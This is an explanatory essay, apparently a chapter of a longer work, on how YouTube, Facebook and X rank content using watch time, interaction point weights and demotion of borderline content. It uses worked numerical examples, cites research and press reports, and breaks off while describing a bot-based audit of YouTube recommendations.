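Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people click, each watching for five minutes. The total is 100 minutes, so the true expected watch time is 100/1,000 = 0.100 minutes per impression. The learned odds are 100/980 = 0.102, which is 2% too high. If 500 people click instead, the true figure is 2,500/1,000 = 2.5 minutes, but the learned odds are 2,500/500 = 5, twice as high. In a simulation in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, the model's estimate was also double the true figure at a click rate of 50%, at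 12.6 minutes instead of 6.3.

Because this error grows with the click rate instead of scaling every score equally, it can change the order of the videos. Suppose half of viewers click on one video and watch for four minutes, while 30% click on another and watch for eight. The second has more expected watch time, 2.4 minutes against 2.0. But the learned odds are about 3.4 for the second and 4.0 for the first, so the model wrongly ranks the more clickable video higher. Apps that start each video automatically have a similar problem, because nearly every impression leads to some viewing. Engineers can adapt the method by replacing the click with something rarer, such as watching beyond a certain threshold.

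Another solution is to predict viewing time directly. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) uses a loss function based on the Tweedie family of distributions, which can model data with many exact zeros and a range of positive values. This suits feeds well because most impressions lead to no viewing and the rest lead to anything from seconds to hours. In an online A/B test, the method increased viewing time and revenue.

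Covington and colleagues tested their weighting on pairs of videos that a user had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the minutes watched on the clicked one as mispredicted. Weighting all examples equally, as a pure click model does, increased this error by 4.1%. The weighting therefore helped to predict watch time, but the test didn't measure whether watch time reflects value. Covington and colleagues acknowledged that they rarely observed users' satisfaction. YouTube had likes and in-product surveys, but far too few to train the network that picked candidate videos, so that network learned from completed viewings instead.

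### What watch time rewards besides value

Ranking by total watch time can favor longer videos, although YouTube told creators in March 2012 that it did not matter whether their videos lasted one minute or one hour. A one-minute video can earn at most one minute per viewing, unless someone replays it. If people watch an average of five minutes of an hour-long video, the one-minute video needs at least five times as many clicks to match its watch time. Within a week of the change, Bounteous' *3 Ways To Take Advantage Of The YouTube Algorithm Change* (2012) pointed out to marketers that YouTube was counting total seconds watched, not the percentage of the video watched.

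Creators can increase watch time by padding their videos. Suppose a tutorial answers a question in three minutes. Of 100 people who click, 90 watch all of it and 10 leave after half a minute, for a total of 275 minutes. The creator then adds an introduction, background and a word about the channel, which pushes the answer to the seventh minute. If half of the 100 viewers now leave after one minute and half stay for seven, the total rises to 400 minutes, although 40 fewer people get the answer.

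In August 2012, YouTube warned creators that making videos longer would not necessarily help, because it is harder to hold people's attention for longer, and gave the example of a comedy sketch that drags on. In the example, the padded version would rank below the shorter one if more than about 70% of viewers left after the first minute. But the limit on padding depends on how much boredom viewers will tolerate, and someone who needs an answer will tolerate more than someone watching a sketch for fun.

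Counting the whole session can make this worse. Some people who abandon the padded tutorial will look for another one on YouTube, and the minutes they spend watching it count towards their session. A session total can therefore reward a failed search, as view counts did, but only to the extent that people watch what they find.

A video's opening affects its total watch time because a viewer who leaves in the first ten seconds adds no more. Creators can respond honestly by getting to the point, or they can promise a result at the start and withhold it until the end. Withholding the result moves the curiosity gap from the headline into the video, and is harder to detect because the viewer stays to the end.

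Series have an advantage under a session measure because each episode leads to the next. Covington and colleagues noted that people usually watch episodic series in order, and their system performed better when they trained it to predict what each person would watch next. A good series deserves some of this advantage. But an episode that stops just before the ending can lead to as much further viewing as one so good that people want more.

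Autoplay starts another video without the viewer choosing it, which makes watch time even weaker evidence of value. A person who has fallen asleep or left the room generates the same watch time as an attentive one unless the platform can tell the difference. Even attentive viewing may not be time well spent. Goodrow admitted on YouTube's blog that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

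### Creators' responses and the effect of advertising rules

In March 2012, YouTube gave its partner channels a downloadable report on watch time, announced in *Analytics Engagement Report Available for Download*, so they could see how their videos performed on the new measure. By August, YouTube had heard from some creators who were making videos longer to collect more watch time, and from others who were making them shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one.

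It is much less clear how common padding became or how much ranking contributed to it. Goodrow told Tandon that most of the videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear, but gave no count. The evidence from publishers is mostly anecdotal, and those with poor figures would have had less reason to share them. A manager at CNN's Great Big Story told Digiday that viewers watched its YouTube videos to the end 70% to 80% of the time, which she took as proof that the videos connected with people.

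Advertising rules also encouraged longer videos. According to ViewsGrowth, a marketing site, creators made videos just over ten minutes long to qualify for mid-roll ads, which interrupt a video partway through. The site is a weak source for how widespread the practice was, but the cutoff gave creators a reason to lengthen videos that didn't depend on how YouTube ranked them.

Ranking by watch time rewards any extra minute that viewers will watch, so it should gradually make both short and long videos longer. An advertising cutoff should instead produce a cluster of videos just above it and a shortage just below, and the cluster should move if YouTube moves the cutoff. A general increase in length is therefore poor evidence that creators are padding videos for ads, just as a cluster at ten minutes reveals little about the effect of ranking. Some subjects need the extra minutes, so neither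 pattern shows that they are worthless. Researchers would have to test that by comparing viewers' ratings of longer and shorter treatments of the same material.

### Choosing thumbnails by watch time

YouTube also uses watch time in a tool that helps creators choose between thumbnails. The creator uploads up to three for a video, YouTube shows them to different viewers, and the thumbnail with the largest share of watch time wins.

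In a hypothetical test, three thumbnails get 10,000 impressions each. A plain one attracts 500 viewers, who stay for four minutes on average. A misleading one attracts 1,000, who stay for one minute, and a mildly exaggerated one attracts 800, who stay for three minutes. The totals are 2,000, 1,000 and 2,400 minutes, or 37%, 19% and 44% of the watch time. The misleading thumbnail would win a test based on clicks, but it comes last on watch time. The exaggerated thumbnail wins, even though its viewers stay for less time than the plain one's. Creators who follow the tool's results will therefore tend to exaggerate up to the point where losing viewers early cancels out the extra clicks.

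### Correcting for length and for noisy watching

Researchers call the advantage of long videos "duration bias". Ranking by the percentage watched would instead favor short videos, which are easier to finish. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan et al., 2022) proposed a correction and tested it on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app.

Zhan and colleagues argued that video length affects the data in two ways. Longer videos allow more viewing, which a prediction of watch time should account for. But a system built to increase watch time also shows longer videos more often, so they are overrepresented in its training data, and the next version of the model recommends them even more. The researchers wanted to keep the first effect and remove the second.

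One method groups videos by length and compares each viewing time with others in the same group. Suppose someone watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip and 40 seconds of a five-minute video. The 12 seconds might be longer than 70% of viewings of similar clips, while the 40 seconds might be longer than only 30% of viewings of five-minute videos. The person spent more time on the long video, but the percentiles suggest they preferred the clip. The model learns to predict percentiles, then converts them into seconds using typical viewing times for videos of that length.

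Converting the prediction back into seconds limits how much the correction helps viewers. In this example, the 70th percentile for the clip is 12 seconds and the 30th percentile for the long video is 40 seconds, so a feed that ranks by predicted seconds will still put the long video first. The method gives the platform a better estimate of watch time, and Zhan and colleagues reported that it substantially increased viewing on Kuaishou. To stop favoring length, a platform would have to rank by percentile and accept that total viewing might fall.

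People also spend time on videos they turn out not to like, because they need a few seconds to decide. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, call this "noisy watching". They treat each watch time as a mixture of the viewer's real interest, the effect of the video's length and this noise. They estimate the length effect and the noise by fitting overlapping bell curves to the watch times for each video length, and smooth the estimates across neighboring lengths. They then use a correction function to recover the viewer's interest.

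As a simplified example, suppose people watch one-minute videos for an average of 6 seconds when they are only sampling them and 46 seconds when they like them. Someone who watches for 26 seconds is halfway between the two, so their interest score is (26 − 6) / (46 − 6) = 0.5. Someone who leaves after 6 seconds scores zero, so the time spent deciding whether to watch doesn't count as interest.

This comes closer to measuring interest than Zhan and colleagues' method, because the output is no longer a number of minutes. Zhao and colleagues reported improvements on two public datasets and in an online A/B test. But both corrections infer interest from viewing time alone. If a withheld ending keeps someone watching for 46 seconds, the formula counts them as fully interested, even if they felt cheated afterwards.

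### The search for "quality watch time"

By 2019, YouTube was looking for a better measure than minutes watched. Bergen and Shaw reported, citing people familiar with the company's plans, that it had introduced two new internal metrics in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. Both metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators, although YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time.

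The first metric was broader than watch time but had the same weakness, because an hour spent arguing in the comments counted as much as an hour learning something. The second addressed complaints from inside and outside the company that ranking by watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. It also required someone to decide what quality meant.

Critics doubted that YouTube could get the answer from viewers. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal audiences like what they already agree with. Her example was Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Ratings can also be skewed downwards, as when crowds of users disliked YouTube's 2018 year-in-review video to protest against its policies. Software had limits too, according to Reza Zadeh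 of the video-analysis company Matroid, who said it could find every video about the moon landing but had difficulty telling which ones denied that the landing happened.

YouTube declined to comment on the new metrics and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time. A spokeswoman said that it used many metrics to measure success, and that it had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", measured partly by surveys, shares and likes. A 2016 paper by Covington and colleagues described a score based mainly on expected watch time, so it may describe the system just before this change. Or YouTube may have added the new signals to a score that was still based mostly on watch time.

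### Watch time in 2025 and 2026

Watch time is still one input to YouTube's and Meta's feeds, though YouTube no longer presents it as the goal. YouTube also measures "valued watch time", the minutes spent on videos that viewers rate highly. Researchers are still working on how to predict watch time and have proposed new corrections for bias, such as *DADF* (2026).

In February 2026, during a Los Angeles trial over compulsive use of social media, a lawyer for the plaintiff pressed Goodrow about YouTube's old billion-hour goal and showed him company documents indicating that engagement was a priority. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose was to give people the most value, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*. YouTube later appealed against the jury's verdict, ABC News reported in July.

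Goodrow's statement may accurately describe what YouTube's managers wanted, since in 2012 they believed that time was the best available evidence of value. But the company set a target for total watch time, and by 2016 its engineers were describing a ranking score based mainly on expected watch time. Goodrow also told the jury that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure, because it wants people to find what they want to watch as quickly as possible. Ranking by watch time does discourage scrolling, since people who are scrolling aren't watching, but it doesn't discourage videos that people watch to the end and then regret.

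## Ranking by comments, reactions and reshares

In January 2018, Facebook began to put more weight on how people interact with each other, mainly through comments, reactions and reshares, which clicks and watch time don't measure. These actions take more effort than watching the next video, so they are stronger evidence that a post mattered to someone. But people also comment because a post made them furious, and a count of comments doesn't distinguish those comments from delighted ones.

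### Facebook's reasons for the change

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. Facebook called the aim "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Publishers and businesses would get less space, and Facebook would go on demoting engagement bait.

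Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change with research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

Facebook's other, less publicized reason was that staff feared users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported this in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drawing on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The two reasons are compatible as long as people who interact more also get more out of the site, which is less likely when they are quarrelling.

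### How many points each interaction earned

Facebook's staff had just over a month to decide how much a comment should count relative to a like. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reported the values they chose for the first half of 2018, citing an internal note from December 2017.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
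| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people were members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same values, except for an RSVP, which they list at 30 points.

To decide how much each type of interaction should count, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Staff also predicted how many more posts people would write, using experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments. The high value of a comment therefore partly reflects how much it encourages its recipient to keep posting, which is weak evidence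 that other people were glad to see the post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society criticized the surveys, telling Metz that they did not appear to cover the content of posts and comments.

MSI was first a count of past interactions, and Facebook used that count to judge its success. To raise the count, the feed had to favor posts that Facebook's models predicted would cause such interactions.

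### A pleasant post and an infuriating one

In this invented example, a feed ranks a friend's photo of a new puppy against another friend's reshare of a post claiming that a local school has banned the national anthem. Each percentage is the predicted chance that a viewer takes that action, and the ranking uses the 2018 points as weights.

| Action | Points | Puppy photo | Anthem post |
|---|---|---|---|
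| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% (love) | 6% (angry) |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Reshare with text | 30 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Score | | 0.74 | 1.89 |

The puppy post gets about 25 responses per 100 viewers and the anthem post gets 16, but the anthem post scores two and a half times as high. Nearly two-thirds of its score comes from comments. Two friends who exchange six long comments while arguing about it add 180 points, as many as 180 likes would.

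The discount for strangers gives some protection. If everyone responding to the anthem post were a stranger, its score would fall to 0.57 and the puppy post would rank first. But the discount does nothing when friends argue under a post that one of them has reshared.

### Credit for the rest of the chain

Facebook's formula also contained a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank highly in one person's feed because of how people further down the chain were expected to respond.

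Facebook has not published the calculation, but a simple version shows why the term favors posts that spread. Let S be the score from direct interactions, and let r be the chance that a viewer reshares the post multiplied by the number of people who see each reshare. If everyone in the chain behaves alike and r is below 1, the total is:

S × (1 + r + r² + …) = S / (1 − r)

Suppose 40 people see each reshare. The puppy post has a 0.3% chance of a reshare, so r is 0.12 and its score rises from 0.74 to 0.84. The anthem post has a 2% chance, so r is 0.8 and its score rises from 1.89 to 9.45. The anthem post's score was about two and a half times the puppy post's and is now about eleven times as high. A real formula would presumably give later interactions less weight, but any positive weight would still widen the gap.

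### Effects on time, satisfaction and well-being

Facebook (2018) announced that it had reduced time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day in the last quarter of 2017. That was about 5% of the total, WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported, or around two minutes per daily user. The drop is poor evidence about the effect of rewarding comments, because it came before MSI ranking launched and the one change Facebook specified was showing fewer viral videos.

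Accounts conflict on how MSI affected the time people spent on Facebook. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that time on Facebook fell, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a research note from November 2019 in which staff reported that MSI had increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be right, because time in the News Feed is only part of time on Facebook.

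The gains didn't extend to every country. By April 2018, Facebook had found that ranking by meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was adding more video to feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

MSI ranking barely increased users' satisfaction. In a 2018 holdout test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, it raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Other large tests gave insignificant or barely significant results for satisfaction with the feed, its relevance and whether it showed the people who mattered to each user. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout group.

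The sample size is unlikely to explain that last result. Even if only 10,000 of the 100,000 were in the holdout group, the survey should have detected an average difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. The result does not rule out larger effects on a small minority, or changes that reached both groups, such as publishers writing angrier posts. Angrier posts may explain why many users told Facebook in repeated surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse, even though the holdout comparison slightly favored the new ranking.

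### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal posts had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint. In November, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed attracted more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

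This is a correlation, and controversial stories might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. But researchers outside Facebook have found similar patterns. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

Political parties said they had changed what they posted. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own negativity, and Spain was in the middle of a bitter dispute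 over Catalan independence. But the parties were admitting to their own conduct, and they described the incentive that the point system would be expected to create.

The effect on news publishers' traffic is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz cite Comscore figures showing that visits in the first half of 2018 fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months. *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) examined Facebook referrals to 136 news sites, using Twitter referrals as a control, and found no detectable fall after the friends-and-family change. The estimate was a 4% fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, and it covers only February and March. It therefore gives little support to a general collapse, but is compatible with losses as large as BuzzFeed's.

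### Facebook's reply

Facebook responded to the press accounts mainly by denying that it had caused political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company added that polarization had fallen in some countries where social media use was high, and that divisive content also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank content. It said it had made the change because of research on well-being, and conceded that more posts from friends and family meant more posts from people with extreme views.

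These are good arguments against treating a ranking formula as the main cause of polarization, but not against the narrower finding by Facebook's own researchers that the formula rewarded negative posts and that parties and publishers were producing more of them. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to accepting that finding when he told reporters that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage.

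### Reducing the weight of anger

Facebook had valued all emoji reactions at five likes since 2017, although it told the news site Mashable that year that they counted only "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced what happened to the angry reaction:

- In 2018, Facebook reduced every reaction to four likes.
- In 2019, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower values for anger, but Facebook rejected the idea of treating emotions differently.
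- In 2020, after research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, it reduced every reaction to 1.5 likes.
- That September, it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

Afterwards, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and that their activity did not change. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large these effects were. Around the same time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment with just a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, so some of the improvement may have come from closing that loophole.

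Activity probably held steady because angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points to the 118 billion from loves and likes. Their weight mattered mostly for the few posts that received many of them.

The fix also left most of the reward for argument in place. With the new reaction values and all other points unchanged, the anthem post in the example falls from 1.89 to 1.59 and the puppy post from 0.74 to 0.62. The anthem post still scores far higher because its comments count as much as before. Facebook looked for ways to separate good comments from bad ones. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked document with a plan to filter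 bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting out of a version of the MSI metric.

### Removing the reshare-chain term

In spring 2020, Facebook removed downstream MSI for posts about civic topics and health. In early tests, reducing it had helped limit the spread of false content, though Hagey and Horwitz do not report by how much.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the metric that had created the problem.

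Because the change applied only to civic and health posts, it depended on a classifier to recognize them. In an internal plan titled *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff warned that the civic classifier missed much of the relevant content in many countries at risk of violence. They proposed a one-month test in those countries that would remove the term for all posts, slow down fast-moving reshares, and demote posts that had already passed through a chain of at least two reshares. They considered such measures more defensible and more thorough because nobody would have to judge individual posts. Facebook had already demoted long reshare chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee wrote that this had reduced inflammatory content.

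### Ignoring comments and shares on political posts

Facebook went further with political posts in August 2021, when it announced that it would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share them, Nieman Lab reported. Internally, staff described a bigger change, in which these predictions no longer raised a political post's score at all.

This finally deals with the anthem post, whose score falls to 0.04 because only its likes still count. But it also demotes a sober report on the school's budget. If 5% of viewers would like the report and 2% would write a significant comment, its score falls from 0.65 to 0.05. The report now ranks above the anthem post but below almost everything that isn't political.

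Something similar seems to have happened on Facebook. Views of publishers that Facebook considered high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report quoted by Social Media Today. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. It is unclear how much of this came from dropping the comment and share predictions, because Facebook was also testing a harsher demotion of political content in the United States and Canada. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* links that test to falls of 40% to 60% in engagement with CNN and Fox News, and says Zuckerberg ended it by late June 2022. The company replied that it had acted on people's wish for less politics in their feeds.

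In an April 2023 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), Facebook said it was still moving its ranking of political content away from engagement and towards survey answers. News became less visible on Facebook from 2021 to 2024, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates.

In January 2025, Meta reversed the approach it had taken to political posts since 2021, which Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called "pretty blunt". He announced that Facebook would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like any other post, using signals such as likes and views. He did not say whether predicted comments and shares would count again. Meta still predicts comments for its feed but does not publish how much weight it gives them.

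### The weights X published

Twitter, now X, did publish its weights. In notes to the code it released in spring 2023, a predicted like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75. A reply was thus worth 27 likes, close to the 30 likes that a long comment was worth on Facebook. According to the notes, engineers originally chose the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, which meant giving rare actions large weights, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

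X also subtracted points for predicted displeasure. Blocking or muting the author, or asking to see less, had a weight of −74, and reporting the post had a weight of −369. Suppose the puppy and anthem posts appeared on X with the same predictions, with love reactions counted as likes and angry ones left out. The puppy post would score 0.26 and the anthem post 0.58. If the model also expected one viewer in 200 to block, mute or ask for less of the anthem post, its score would drop to 0.21, below the puppy post's. The penalty works only if annoyed people use those controls, because someone who replies to argue raises the score. An experiment on Twitter, described with survey-based ranking, tested how far such a formula departs from what users say they want.

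The code that X released in January 2026 still lowers a post's score for predicted blocks, mutes and reports. But X left out the numerical weights, so outsiders can no longer calculate how many likes a reply is worth.

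## Demoting content that comes close to breaking the rules

Changing the weight of a comment or reaction affects every post that receives one, but Facebook and YouTube have also lowered the scores of particular posts and videos because of their content, including many that their rules permit. Both companies use "borderline content" to mean material that comes close to breaking a rule. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* gives sexually suggestive photos, profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech as examples. YouTube's examples in January 2019 included videos that promote a phony miracle cure or claim the earth is flat.

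### Zuckerberg's curve

In a 2018 note quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Zuckerberg claimed that people engage more, on average, with posts that come close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. By his account, engagement would stay fairly low as posts got closer to the limit, then climb steeply just before it. He added that this was true wherever Facebook drew the line, so banning more would only move the peak to posts just inside the new limit.

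Zuckerberg's remedy was to reduce a post's distribution more the closer it came to breaking the rules. Search Engine Journal quotes him as wanting a curve on which "distribution declines as content gets more sensational", so that people would no longer gain by getting as close to the line as possible. According to Bloomberg's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook Changes Algorithm to Reduce Viral Posts*, he told reporters that Facebook would now reduce the distribution of such posts.

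The penalty reverses the incentive only if it grows faster than engagement. In this invented example, a creator chooses between four versions of a post. Each version's score is its engagements per 100 viewers, times a multiplier if there is a penalty. The feed gives each version 100 views per point.

| Version (invented figures) | Engagements per 100 viewers | Views, no penalty | Views, only the edge version halved | Growing penalty (multiplier) | Views, growing penalty | Engagements, growing penalty |
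|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 25 |
| Pointed | 6 | 600 | 600 | 0.8 | 480 | 29 |
| Provocative | 9 | 900 | 900 | 0.5 | 450 | 41 |
| At the edge | 15 | 1,500 | 750 | 0.25 | 375 | 56 |

Halving views of only the edge version makes the provocative version, just outside the penalized zone, the best choice. The growing penalty makes views fall at every step toward the edge. But a creator who wants comments and shares still does best with the edge version, because its viewers respond three times as often. To remove that advantage as well, the edge version's multiplier must be below (5/15)², or about 0.11. This is a cut of 89%, compared with the 67% needed to equalize views.

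These figures also depend on Facebook recognizing every edge post. If it misses more than a third of them, edge posts would still average more than 500 views even if Facebook hid every one it recognized, so no penalty would be large enough.

Meta says that the size of a demotion can depend on how confident its systems are and how often the poster has broken the rules before. But confidence is only a rough indicator of how close a post comes to breaking the rules. A classifier may have high confidence that a photo is mildly suggestive and low confidence about a vicious post full of slang that was rare in its training data.

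### How YouTube identifies borderline videos

YouTube's project grew out of the October 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which its system kept recommending videos that called the attack a hoax. *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* (Thompson, Wired, 2020) describes the method that engineers then developed.

Staff, many of them from the policy department, wrote about three dozen questions for human raters. Raters judge whether a video is "inaccurate, misleading, or deceptive", with categories such as urban legend, unsubstantiated conspiracy theory and contradiction of expert consensus. They also judge whether it encourages risky behavior or is intolerant of a group, with a supplementary question about satire. Goodrow told Thompson that raters agreed more often on specific questions like these than on whether something was "harmful misinformation".

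Up to nine people rate each video, spending about five minutes on it in addition to watching it. Doctors rate the medical videos. Once raters had judged tens of thousands of videos, engineers trained a classifier to predict their judgements from a video's title, description, comments and transcript. The pictures often helped little because many of these videos show only a person talking or a series of still images.

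The classifier also uses "co-watches", the videos people typically watch before or after a given one. These help distinguish a National Geographic film about flat-earth beliefs from a film that promotes them, because the two have similar words in their titles but different audiences. The same signal could count against an accurate history of the Freemasons if its main viewers were conspiracy theorists.

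The result is a score for how likely a video is to be borderline. The recommendation system uses this score alongside its other signals. YouTube began with recommendations in the United States and said the change would apply to less than 1% of the videos on the site. These borderline videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

### The 70% drop and the 0.5% goal

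In December 2019, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that more than 30 changes had led to an average 70% drop in US watch time on borderline content recommended from channels that viewers didn't subscribe to. YouTube compared four weeks in September and October with January, when it began the demotions.

YouTube wrote in 2021 that its longer-term goal was to keep views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. In a fact sheet, YouTube applies the goal only to recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to, and doesn't specify what the 0.5% is a share of. People were watching a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2016, so 0.5% of views would be five million hours a day if those views were of average length.

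The 70% figure compares two periods without a control group, so it includes any change in what people uploaded or wanted to watch. YouTube didn't explain in its announcement how it measured borderline viewing, but if it used the same classifier that triggers the demotions, videos the classifier missed would be absent from both periods. For example, if the classifier recognized half of all borderline viewing, and YouTube cut that half by 70% while the other half stayed the same, the true fall would be 35%. Outsiders can't check this because YouTube has not released the data.

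The figure also excludes people who arrive by other routes. In August 2020, a conspiracy video by Millie Weaver, a contributor to the site Infowars, got over a million views in about a day. People shared it more than 53,000 times on Facebook and linked to it in dozens of Reddit threads, Thompson reports. YouTube later considered disabling links to borderline videos, or warning people who followed those links, according to Tubefilter (2022).

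### Does borderline content engage people more?

Goodrow disagreed with Zuckerberg, at least about YouTube. He wrote on YouTube's blog in 2021 that the company had seen no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average. A spokesperson had earlier told Bloomberg that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo's *YouTube Says ‘Extreme’ Videos Don’t Do Well* called that claim strange.

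The two men may have been measuring different things. Engagement on Facebook includes comments and reshares, which anger can increase, as the BuzzFeed list about white people showed. Goodrow's example was about views. He noted that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than claiming it is round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average.

By 2021, YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years. A video's views depend on how often YouTube shows it as well as on how people respond to it. For example, a flat-earth video that 20% of people click on would get 200 views if YouTube showed it to 1,000 people, while an astronomy video that only 5% click on would get 5,000 views if YouTube showed it to 100,000.

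Filtering can also create the opposite error. Cunningham and colleagues warn that researchers can't easily infer how quality and engagement are related from the items users see, because the feed has already selected those items on both. Suppose there are four ordinary posts and four borderline ones, and each group has predicted engagement rates of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. The feed uses these rates as scores, halves them for borderline posts, and shows every post that scores at least 7%. Users see three ordinary posts, with an average rate of 12%, and one borderline post, with a rate of 16%. The borderline posts look more engaging only because they need a rate of at least 14% to appear, while ordinary posts need 7%.

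The claims also rest on average responses from different groups of people. Goodrow said that, in surveys, borderline content satisfied only a very small portion of viewers. But a feed mostly shows such videos to people predicted to want them. If 2% of users love a kind of video and the rest ignore it, its average appeal is low, but ranking by predicted watch time will still show those 2% a lot of it.

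Zuckerberg's claim has some support, at least on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal analysis in which items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. Many people at their workshop reported similar patterns, though not for every kind of content. But "low quality" also includes a lot of content that doesn't come close to breaking the rules, such as spam and copied posts. YouTube's test of demoting tabloid-style videos, covered under return visits, supports Goodrow's view that a platform can demote such material without losing watch time in the long run.

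A better test, which neither man cited, would show borderline and ordinary items to randomly chosen users, with no ranking or penalty, and then compare users' actions and later opinions for the two kinds of item.

### What independent audits found

Outside researchers have instead mostly studied whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, found seven studies of this, six of which implicated the recommendation system. The answer depends heavily on whether researchers use automated accounts to measure what YouTube offers or browsing records to measure what people choose.

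In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two. They selected 125 desktop viewing histories of real Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube's system had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

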